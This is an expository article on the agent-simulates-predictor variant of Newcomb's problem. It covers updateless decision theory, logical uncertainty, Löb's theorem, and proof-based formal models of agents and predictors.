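# Declining to compute when facing a predictor: the agent-simulates-predictor problem and logical updatelessness

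## Background: Newcomb's problem, predictors as programs and facts not yet derived

The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. In this variant, the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has forecast it will do, and it ends up with less money as a result. One proposed remedy is for the agent not to do this calculation. Another, logical updatelessness, lets the agent calculate but has it act on a plan it fixed beforehand.

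### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a powerful predictor forecasts the choice. If it predicts one-boxing, it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise it leaves that box empty.

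Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by their effects. By the time the agent chooses, nothing can change the contents of the opaque box. If the box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by the outcome an agent should expect on learning that it had taken them. If the predictor never errs, the agent should expect $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through a case where the predictor is right 75% of the time, so one-boxers can expect $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

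Causalists accept this arithmetic but deny that it settles the question. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives their reply in a form due to Nancy Cartwright: one-boxing is good evidence that you will be rich but an ineffective strategy for getting rich, because nothing you do now affects what is in the box.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) finds the policy, meaning the mapping from observations to actions, that is best by its prior beliefs, and then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it has observed. In Newcomb's problem UDT one-boxes, as EDT does. The two theories recommend different actions in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.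 An EDT agent that sees heads updates on it and refuses, because it no longer has anything to gain by paying. A UDT agent pays, because it still judges the policies by its beliefs from before the toss. By those beliefs, an agent that starts with $100 ends with $5,050 on average if its policy is to pay, and with $100 if its policy is to refuse.

In UDT1, the early version of UDT, the agent takes the input it has received and picks the output that does best according to its prior. In UDT1.1, the corrected version, it picks the best policy for all possible inputs, then gives the output that policy assigns to the input it received. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with another coin. Someone shows the agent one face of the coin and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent, shown the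 opposite face, chooses differently. If a UDT1 agent's prior leads it to expect the simulation to take $10, it will take $10 too, since a mismatch pays nothing. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible policies, finds that "$20 on either face" pays most, and takes $20.

### When agent and predictor are programs

Nozick's story doesn't explain how the predictor works. Wei Dai supplied an explanation in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the forum post in which he introduced UDT. Dai models the agent as a program S that receives a string X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return a string Y. The world is another program, P, that calls S at some point as it runs, and in a Newcomb-like case the predictor is part of P.

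Choosing Y then has consequences that CDT leaves out. Any program that calls S on input X will receive Y. There may also be a different program, S′, that never calls S but provably returns the same outputs, so it too will return Y on X. Dai calls these effects the logical consequences of the choice. A one-boxer can reply to the causalist that although the predictor finished its work yesterday, what it computed depends mathematically on what the agent's program returns.

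Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the reasoning this calls for as a logical counterfactual. The reasoner supposes that the decision algorithm outputs a given action, and lets everything that logically depends on that output vary with it. They acknowledge that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalise this. They also stress that the predictor need not be perfect. An artificial agent whose programmers can predict its choice with 90% accuracy may already be in a Newcomb-like situation with them.

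Once both parties are programs, each may be able to inspect the other's code, and how long each can run matters. A predictor that runs the agent and copies its answer needs at least as much time as the agent does. The agent cannot also run the predictor, since two programs that each try to run the other never finish. Such a predictor also gives causalists a reason to one-box. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulation, and gives each a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the box to be filled. Cooper and colleagues calculate the causal expected advantage of one-boxing as 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500.

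But a predictor can also work from a general description of the agent without running it. If a program calculates for a billion steps and then returns "one-box" regardless of the result, reading its last line is enough to predict its choice. A predictor might also establish that every program of a certain design two-boxes, and then check only that the agent has that design. This can take far less time than the agent uses, so the predictor can be right even if it is much less powerful than the agent. The agent may then have time to run the entire predictor and learn the prediction before choosing, as in the agent-simulates-predictor problem.

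The simulation argument for one-boxing is much weaker here because no copy of the agent runs inside the predictor. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the prediction, on the grounds that anything certain to act exactly as the agent does should be treated as a copy of it. This is a claim about what an agent ought to count as itself, and a causalist can reasonably reject it.

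### Facts that are settled but not yet derived

If the predictor is a known program with a known input, its output is a logical fact, which computation or proof alone can settle. The agent may still not know it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish this kind of ignorance from the ordinary kind using the example of a computer whose algorithm we know. We might be unable to say what it will output because its input was determined by a coin toss we did not see, in which case we have to look at the coin. Or the computer might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and we have not done the calculation. This second kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty, and we can resolve it with enough time to compute, without observing anything new.

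Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts that a reasoner has not yet derived. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then every statement implies B, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. An ideal reasoner therefore learns nothing from calculation, but a real one can. Someone who gives B a probability of 10% today and calculates the digit overnight will give it 0% or 100% tomorrow, so the calculation serves as an observation.

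Under UDT, an agent chooses by its prior and does not update on what it observes, but the theory's design left open whether a calculation counts as an observation. Dai gave the agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for forming beliefs about the consequences of its outputs, and left mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a deeper problem. A UDT agent defers to an earlier self that could foresee every possible situation, but a reasoner with limited time never had such an earlier self, because it keeps thinking of new possibilities.

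Logical certainty also creates a problem for EDT. If an agent knows its own source code and all the consequences of that code, it knows what it will do. Every other action then has probability zero, so EDT cannot evaluate those actions, because calculating an expectation conditional on any of them would require dividing by zero.

### Proofs, trust and Löb's theorem

Most exact treatments of these problems have agents and predictors search for proofs in a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check each step. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, so PA can also express statements such as "this program returns two-box". There are finitely many proofs up to any fixed length, so a search through all of them must end, but their number grows exponentially with the length allowed.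 A bound on proof length therefore limits both how long a program searches and what it can deduce.

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system is always consistent, but a consistent system may not be sound. For example, if PA is consistent, then so is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger system may be able to prove it. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is more than enough for ordinary mathematics and proves that PA is sound.

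The difference affects what an agent facing a predictor can infer. Suppose the predictor works in PA and has proved that the agent will two-box. An agent that reasons in ZFC can infer "I two-box" from "PA proves that I two-box", but an agent that reasons in PA cannot make that inference in general.

Löb's theorem says exactly how little licence it has. For any sentence X, if PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X. In symbols, with □X for "X is provable":

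□(□X → X) → □X

Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove "if PA proves S, then S" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, Patrick LaVictoire's 2015 expository note for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the theorem to "2 + 2 = 5". Since that sentence is false, "PA does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that "2 + 2 = 5" is unprovable in PA, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows.

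The theorem matters to decision theory because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe, as LaVictoire writes in the introduction reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). *Embedded Agency* gives an example in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. Its program searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5; if not, it takes the $10.

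Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose X has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10 and a conditional with a false antecedent counts as true. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10. Versions of the theorem also cover searches with a limit on proof length, so limiting the search does not automatically remove such effects.

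### Probabilities for unproven sentences

A proof search gives no information about a sentence until it succeeds, but an agent may need a provisional estimate before then to make a choice. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm, the logical inductor, that provides such estimates. It assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and revises them each day as a slow deductive process proves theorems.

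Its definition rests on an analogy with a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the sentence's probability on day n is the price, in dollars, at which anyone may buy or sell a share that day. The sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a polynomial-time program could generate can earn unbounded profits while risking only a finite amount.

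Garrabrant and colleagues derive several properties from this single condition. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and long before then the inductor learns patterns faster than deduction can confirm them. If the far digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. It also comes to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. This is sensible for a forecaster but could cause trouble for an agent that is supposed to stand by an earlier plan.

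*Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm uses resources inefficiently, that its guarantees hold only in the limit or after a time for which there is no good bound, and that it is not a decision procedure, since it does not select which questions to work on. But the algorithm does assign probabilities to logical claims day by day, so a claim about a digit of pi can have one probability on day 100, before any proof has appeared, and another on day 10,000. An agent that wants to act on its prior about a mathematical fact therefore has to choose which day's probability to use.

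## How an agent that can deduce the prediction ends up poorer

Gary Drescher proposed the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP) in April 2010. Wei Dai and others had been discussing a similar difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Drescher simplified their cases into a variant of Newcomb's problem. Vladimir Slepnev published Drescher's statement of the problem on LessWrong in May 2011, along with a formal model of his own in which both parties search for proofs.

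### The argument for taking both boxes

Drescher kept the boxes from Newcomb's problem and the predictor's rule for filling them, but added details about the predictor and the agent. The predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely before choosing.

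The agent loses money through the following steps:

1. The agent knows the predictor's program and its input, so it can deduce the prediction.
2. Having deduced it, the agent gives that prediction a probability of 1 and the alternative a probability of 0.
3. Conditioning on an action leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. The agent therefore expects the same prediction, and the same contents in the opaque box, whichever action it considers.
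4. With the contents fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes.
5. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and computing power, so it can follow all of this reasoning. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The claim about conditioning follows from the definition of conditional probability. Let E be the prediction that the agent has deduced, and let A be any action to which it gives a probability above zero. Since E is certain, the probability of "E and A" is just the probability of A, and so

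P(E | A) = P(E and A) / P(A) = P(A) / P(A) = 1.

The predictor can make its forecast without first knowing what the agent's simulation will show. The agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 if the simulation shows a forecast of one-boxing, and $0 with $1,000 if it shows a forecast of two-boxing, so it takes both boxes either way. The predictor needs to know only that the agent will learn the forecast, so its calculation can be much shorter than the agent's.

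The agent gets $1,000. An agent with the same theory that is too weak to run the predictor still expects the prediction to match its choice, so it one-boxes. A predictor that understands this fills the box, and the weaker agent gets $1,000,000. A program that does no reasoning and simply returns "one-box" gets the same amount, since the predictor can easily see what it will do.

The stronger agent is $999,000 worse off even though it has made no factual mistake. Its simulation of the predictor is accurate, the predictor's forecast is correct, and the agent is right that the opaque box is empty. This differs from the example of the $5 and $10 bills, where the agent goes wrong because it finds a misleading proof about an action it doesn't take.

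### Why UDT does not prevent the loss

UDT does prevent a very similar loss. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the larger sum. An EDT agent that saw a full box would update on what it saw and take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty. A UDT agent compares policies using the beliefs it had before it looked. Under those beliefs, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000, so the agent follows that policy even when it can see both sums.

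UDT one-boxes when the box is transparent because the view through the glass is an input, and UDT does not update on inputs. In ASP, an agent that can simulate the predictor can in effect see into the opaque box too, but it learns the prediction by calculating from things it already knew. The prediction is a logical fact, and according to Dai, UDT1.1, the version that selects a policy for all possible inputs, still updates on logical facts. If the agent does enough calculation before comparing policies, the prior it uses for the comparison already gives one prediction a probability of 1. The opaque box then has the same contents under every policy, so two-boxing comes out ahead.

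More computing power would normally be harmless, because an agent that has it can do anything a weaker agent can, including stopping early. But Slepnev observed that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". They used all the power they had, and a predictor that knew this could rely on them to do so.

### A number game in which the better predictor gets less

The same thing can happen when two players bargain. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything.

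Once the agent has simulated the human and knows the number, its best reply is whatever remains of the 10. The human can take advantage of this without knowing how UDT works, as long as they know that the opponent is a very good predictor and will want the most money it can still get.

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human receives | Agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | $2 | $8 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
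| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | any number | $10 if the agent writes 0, otherwise nothing | nothing |

The human writes 9 and the agent writes 1. Writing 10 would be riskier for the human, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and so have no reason to write 0. Soares and Fallenstein say it is almost as if the human had an "epistemic high ground", and they find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

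A simpler program could do better than the UDT agent. Suppose the human knows they face a program that always writes 5. The human's best number is then 5, and the program gets $5. The UDT agent cannot get this result by switching to 5 after it has simulated a human who writes 9, because the total would be 14 and the agent would lose the $1 it could have had. As in ASP, the agent's reply is the best one available given what it has deduced, and the other party acted as it did because it expected such a reply.

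Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's post of May 2011, but Dai has pointed out that the post doesn't contain it and says that, as far as he knows, he was the first to come up with it. Slepnev did include the game in a list of open problems, under the name "the stupid winner paradox", where he added that two superintelligences could presumably agree on $5 each.

The stronger player can end up poorer even if its predictions are imperfect. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by Gram_Stone, shrinks the game so that the numbers run from 0 to 3 and their total may not exceed 3. A player who writes 1 gets $1 whether the other player writes 1 or 2. A player who writes 2 gets $2 if the other writes 1, and nothing if the other also writes 2. Suppose the stronger player predicts the weaker one's number correctly with probability p and gives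 the best reply to its prediction. Writing 2 is then worth 2p dollars on average to the weaker player, while writing 1 is worth a certain $1, so writing 2 is better whenever p is above one half. At 60% accuracy, for example, writing 2 is worth $1.20.

Despite the post's title, several readers thought the game was closer to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best reply to a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, but the best reply here to an opponent who writes 2 is to write 1, just as a driver in Chicken should swerve if the other won't. A driver facing a perfect predictor can decide not to swerve, and the predictor has to swerve instead.

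In the number game, the weaker player seems to profit simply from making a commitment, as bargainers often do. One reader noted that the result would be the same if the human showed the agent a 9 and left the room before the agent could write anything. The human gains whatever the agent gives up. Commitment explains less about ASP, where the predictor has no stake in the outcome and does not bargain. Nobody receives the $999,000 that the agent misses, and the agent's own way of choosing is enough to produce the loss.

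### Whether the prediction depends on the choice

One objection is that the problem contradicts itself. To work out what the predictor does, we assume that it foresees the agent's choice, so the prediction seems to depend on that choice. But we work out what the agent does by assuming that the prediction stays the same whichever action the agent considers.

The events are consistent, however. The predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent's simulation correctly shows this forecast, and the agent two-boxes. One of the two assumptions is about how the prediction varies between programs, and the other is about what a single program can deduce. The prediction varies with what the programs do, so a program that plainly one-boxes is predicted to one-box. Any given program still faces only one prediction, which it can deduce.

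No predictor can be right about every agent that is able to simulate it, because an agent could simulate the predictor and then do the opposite of the forecast. ASP only requires the predictor to be right about an agent that takes both boxes whichever forecast it finds.

The objection does show that "depends on" needs a definition. In UDT's sense, the prediction does not depend on the agent's choice if the agent can derive the prediction. A defender of the problem can accept this and still ask whether decisions should be based on that sense of dependence. Citing UDT's verdict would not settle the question, because the verdict relies on the disputed definition.

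A critic can also accept the story and deny that it shows anything wrong with the agent. If the agent can calculate the predictor's output, the predictor is in effect a rock with "two-box" written on it. The box that comes with such a rock is empty, so taking the extra $1,000 is correct. Another agent may have become rich by meeting a rock with "one-box" written on it, but that agent faced a different problem. On this view, comparing the two agents is no more informative than comparing two people who inherited different amounts. In the number game, the critic likewise treats the human as a rock with "9" written on it, to which 1 is the right reply.

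Thirteen years after a critic raised this objection, Dai replied that the predictor, unlike a rock, reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent. It knows that the agent uses UDT1.1, can simulate the predictor, will update on the result, and will then prefer two-boxing whatever the result was. The human in the number game can likewise reason that the opponent will simulate any decision and play the best response, and can therefore demand $9. The predictor's forecast and the human's demand both follow from the agent's design, so the difference between the two box-takers isn't luck, as it would be with an inheritance.

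This reply answers the claim that the problem just stipulates an unlucky prediction. It does not show that the agent, once it has deduced that the box is empty, could gain anything by leaving the $1,000. A causalist would say the same of the ordinary Newcomb's problem and recommend two-boxing in both. Two-boxing in ASP is harder to defend for someone who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that the prediction depends logically on what the agent's program returns. The ASP predictor also bases its forecast on facts about the agent's program, so that person has to explain why the agent's ability to finish a calculation removes the dependence. One possible explanation is that dependence is always relative to what the agent knows. But then the agent can destroy a valuable dependence by thinking, and Slepnev considered it unexplained that a human can win in this situation when UDT cannot.

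### Whether the problem is well posed and fair

Another criticism is that ASP is ill-posed. If a strategy is a function from observations to decisions, and a world is a function from strategies to outcomes, then a decision theory takes a world and a ranking of outcomes and returns a strategy. Under these definitions a predictor is part of the world, so it can examine the agent's strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. Drescher's predictor relies on knowledge of the decision theory, which the definitions don't allow.

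Without a restriction like this, one can take any decision theory, however absurd, and construct a problem that only that theory can win. A world might pay a dollar only to agents whose source code, read as a number, is prime. The agent's choices would not affect the payment, so failing to collect the dollar would not be evidence of how well it chooses.

But ASP differs from that case because the predictor uses its knowledge of the decision theory only to forecast a decision. A program that always one-boxes gets the $1,000,000, unlike one that always two-boxes. The definitions also assume away part of what UDT has to work out, by giving the agent a world that takes its strategy as an explicit argument. The agent can then try "one-box" and "two-box" in turn and see that one-boxing pays more, which turns ASP back into an ordinary Newcomb's problem. An agent that is part of its world has no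 such function. Its world may contain a disguised copy of its code, or someone who has studied the code, and no general procedure will detect every such connection. The agent has to discover how the outcome depends on its action, and in ASP its method of discovery leads it to conclude that the outcome doesn't depend on its action at all.

Chris Leong raised a related worry on LessWrong, asking whether ASP is a fair problem. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, accepts that no algorithm can do well on every problem, since a problem might punish every agent that does not choose the first option in alphabetical order. It defends Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on which decision the agent makes, not on how the agent reaches it. Leong doubted that this defence covers ASP, where the predictor may be wrong about an agent whose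 algorithm is too complex for it. He added that an unfair problem may still be worth considering.

His doubt is reasonable for some agents. An agent that one-boxes for reasons too intricate for the predictor to follow might find the opaque box empty, even though an agent that one-boxes for simple reasons would find it full. But the predictor fully understands Drescher's agent and forecasts its choice correctly. A predictor that looked only at decisions would also have left the box empty, so the unfairness Leong describes cannot explain why this agent ends up with $1,000. The formal models may contain a different handicap, because the agent's proof system in them cannot prove that the predictor's is consistent. According to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one could defend two-boxing there for that reason.

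Those who answered Leong disagreed about what fairness should mean. Slepnev had defined three classes of problem that are fair for UDT: single-player games structured as a tree of moves, programs with access to an oracle that determines whether any given program halts, and formulas in provability logic. ASP does not translate into any of them. He agreed that ASP seems unfair in spirit, and left open whether someone could find a suitable class of ordinary programs.

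Another respondent proposed making the problem fair by repeating it many times. In this version the predictor is a logical inductor, and both parties know the outcomes of all earlier rounds, perhaps because each round allows enough computing power to simulate the previous ones. The predictor eventually learns any regular pattern in the agent's choices, whatever source code produces them, so the payoffs come to depend only on the agent's policy. This removes Leong's difficulty about complex algorithms, but it also changes the problem, because Drescher's predictor has to rely on general knowledge of the agent's decision theory, while this one can learn from a long record of the agent's choices.

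Dai rejected sorting problems by whether they are fair. He counted a problem as fair if it captured some aspect of a real one, and he thought ASP captured something about bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem captures something about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also thought ASP was probably solvable. He had sketched a theory called UDT2 that he believed handled it better than UDT1.1, although the theory was less elegant than he had hoped. He saw no reason to define a class of problems that excludes ASP if a theory can do well on ASP without doing badly elsewhere.

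Leong's intuition was that a decision theory that does well on problems like ASP would do poorly on others. Dai replied that if one theory does well only on ASP-like problems and another does well only on the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faces and apply the appropriate theory. This combined procedure would itself be a decision theory that does well on both kinds. But if the agent has to simulate the predictor to identify the problem, it will already have deduced the prediction by the time it selects a theory. So the combined procedure helps only if the agent can recognise an ASP-like problem from a partial description and stop before simulating the predictor, or if the theory it selects can still recommend one-boxing to an agent that knows what is in the box.

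## The problem in agents that search for proofs

Drescher's statement of the problem does not define a "high-level understanding" of an agent or what counts as deducing a prediction. Slepnev's model of May 2011 makes both exact by representing the agent and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire added two more models, which are mirror images of each other. The agent gets $1,000,000 in one and $1,000 in the other.

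### How a proof-based agent chooses

A deterministic program will select exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a decision theory must still explain what "would happen" if the program took a different one. Slepnev had offered an answer in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His agent can read its own source code and the world's. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of sentences of the form "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u". When the search ends, it takes the action with the highest proven payoff.

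In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent twice, first to decide how to fill the opaque box and then to work out the payoff. The agent can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000 without examining its own code, so it one-boxes.

Every such sentence about the action not taken is true, whatever the payoff, because its "if" part is false. A reader of Slepnev's post explained why the agent nevertheless doesn't find proofs of contradictory payoffs. Suppose the agent's proof system is consistent and the agent takes action a. Running the agent is a finite calculation, so the system can prove that the agent takes a, and it cannot then prove two different payoffs for a without contradicting itself. Now suppose the system proved two different payoffs for the other action, b. Together they would imply that the agent does not take b. Any payoff for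 b would follow from that, including one large enough to make the agent take b, which contradicts the assumption that it takes a.

The agent cannot use this argument. The argument depends on the agent's system being consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency. Slepnev gives his predictor this assumption as an axiom, so the predictor can use the argument.

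### Slepnev's model

The agent generates every proof up to length M and takes the action with the greatest proven payoff. The predictor generates every proof up to length N, which is much smaller than M. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the boxes accordingly. The predictor's proof system has an axiom stating that the agent's system is consistent.

The gap between N and M has to be very large. The predictor's search takes a number of steps exponential in N, and the agent needs enough room to trace them all. The predictor needs only enough room for a general argument about the agent's design:

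1. The agent can trace the predictor's entire run, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains X dollars, for some X. The predictor doesn't yet know what X is.
2. The agent will therefore find proofs that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. Suppose the agent one-boxes anyway. Since it takes the action with the greatest proven payoff, it must have found a different proof, according to which one-boxing pays more than X + 1,000.
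4. If the agent does one-box, its system can prove that it does. The system then proves two different payoffs for what actually happens, which is a contradiction.
5. The axiom rules out a contradiction, so the agent two-boxes.

The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, X turns out to be 0, and the agent collects $1,000.

The proof in step 4 that the agent one-boxes would have to trace the agent's run, so it would be far longer than M. Neither the agent nor the predictor writes it down, but this doesn't matter, because the axiom covers proofs of every length.

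The agent finds proofs that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. One reader called the proof about one-boxing spurious, but the word fits only loosely. *Embedded Agency* uses it for the proof about the $5 and $10 bills, which relies on the agent's own choice. The proof here goes through the predictor's program and does not rely on what the agent itself will do. Still, the box is empty because agents of this design two-box, so "if the agent one-boxes, it gets nothing" is a poor guide to what a program that one-boxes would have received.

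### The lemma behind LaVictoire's models

LaVictoire gave one party the axioms of PA and the other those of ZFC. Both of his results rest on a lemma about programs that return either 1 or 2. Let A be such a program, and suppose ZFC has a short proof, around log N symbols long, that A finishes within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of about that length that

A = 1 ↔ □PA(A = 1),

where □PA means "PA proves that". In words, A returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does.

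If PA proves that A returns 1, then A returns 1, because ZFC proves PA sound. Conversely, if A returns 1, PA can prove it by writing out the program's run step by step. ZFC can prove that this PA proof exists without writing out the run, so the ZFC proof can be about as short as the number N written in digits.

LaVictoire put the length of PA's proof at no more than a fixed multiple of N, but a commenter corrected this. A Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, writes symbols on a tape, and describing the tape after N steps can take about N symbols. A proof that describes the tape after every step therefore needs at least roughly N² symbols. The commenter wasn't sure how many more symbols PA needs to get from each description to the next, but would have been surprised if the total were not polynomial in N. The correction doesn't affect LaVictoire's results, because in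 both models the party that reasons in PA can search proofs of any length. It would matter in a model where both searches have limits, because it affects how far apart the limits must be.

### An agent that trusts the predictor

In both models the agent runs through the possible payoffs from best to worst: $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. For each one it looks for a proof that some action leads to that payoff, and it takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it never finds a proof, it two-boxes. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It fills the opaque box if it proves one-boxing and otherwise leaves the box empty.

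Let the agent search ZFC proofs up to length N, and let the predictor search all PA proofs. The agent's search is long but finite, so PA can prove its outcome. The lemma applies to the agent. (The agent does take exponentially many steps, but a number like 2^N needs few symbols, so ZFC can still prove briefly that the search ends.) ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does, and the agent can derive

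A = 1 → □PA(A = 1) → the box is full → the payoff is $1,000,000.

We must also check that the agent doesn't find a proof of something better first. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, it would two-box. PA would prove that it did, so the predictor would leave the box empty and the agent would get $1,000. ZFC can also prove this true payoff, which contradicts the first proof, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The same reasoning rules out a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000. So if ZFC is consistent, the first proof the agent finds is that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does, and the predictor fills the box.

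The agent never works out the forecast before it chooses. It proves only that the forecast will match whatever it does.

### An agent that simulates the predictor

Suppose the searches are swapped, so that the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches all PA proofs. To establish that no proof of any length exists, an agent needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever halts.

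This time the predictor's search is the finite one, so by the lemma, PA proves which forecast it makes. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and two-boxes. If the forecast is two-boxing, the agent cannot find a proof that any action pays either of the two highest amounts. It would act on such a proof and not receive the money, which is impossible because PA is sound. The agent therefore moves on to the next payoff, finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000, and two-boxes. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty.

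| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| What the agent proves about one-boxing | it pays $1,000,000 | it pays $0 |
| Agent's choice | one-boxes | two-boxes |
| Agent receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The simulating agent has no proof that "if the agent one-boxes, the payoff is $1,000,000". By tracing the predictor, it can prove that the predictor found a ZFC proof of two-boxing. But PA cannot prove that ZFC's theorems are true, so it can't rule out that ZFC proved something false and that the agent will one-box and find the box empty. For the trusting agent, one-boxing can't mean that the predictor is wrong, because ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true.

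### Computing power and strength of axioms

A longer search and a stronger set of axioms are different advantages. An agent that searches PA proofs forever will never find a proof that PA is consistent, unless PA is inconsistent, but ZFC has a fairly short one. In LaVictoire's models, each party has one of these advantages, and the agent does better with the stronger axioms. With the longer search, it can simulate the predictor but loses because it cannot trust the predictor's reasoning.

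But stronger axioms alone are not enough. Researchers who wrote a program to calculate the choices of such agents tested one that can search without limit, in PA or in PA with added consistency axioms. Its predictor fills the box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. The agent found no proof it could act on, so it took the default action its designers had chosen. The trusting agent in LaVictoire's model succeeds partly because its search is finite, so PA can prove how the search turns out. When the search is unlimited, PA may fail to prove what the agent does, and one-boxing no longer guarantees a full box.

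In Slepnev's model, an agent cannot make up for missing axioms with a very long search. It can examine every proof the predictor can write and confirm that none ends in a contradiction, but that is not enough to trust the forecast. If the forecast of two-boxing were false, the proof of the resulting contradiction would include a trace of the agent's own run, so it would be longer than any proof the agent can examine.

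A proof that could rule out long contradictions without checking each one might be a useful shortcut. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (Monroe, 2026) studies when such shortcuts exist. Let S be a proof system, and consider the statement that S contains no contradiction of n symbols or fewer. The logician Pavel Pudlák showed that, for a broad class of systems, S has a proof of this statement whose length is polynomial in n. He conjectured that S has no polynomial-length proofs of the same statement about S plus the axiom "S is consistent".

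Slepnev's predictor has that additional axiom if its system is otherwise the same as the agent's. If Pudlák's conjecture is true, the proof the agent needs to show that the predictor's system has no proof of a contradiction up to a given length grows faster than any polynomial in that length. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and as Monroe notes, a proof would also settle a major open question in complexity theory by showing that NP and coNP are different.

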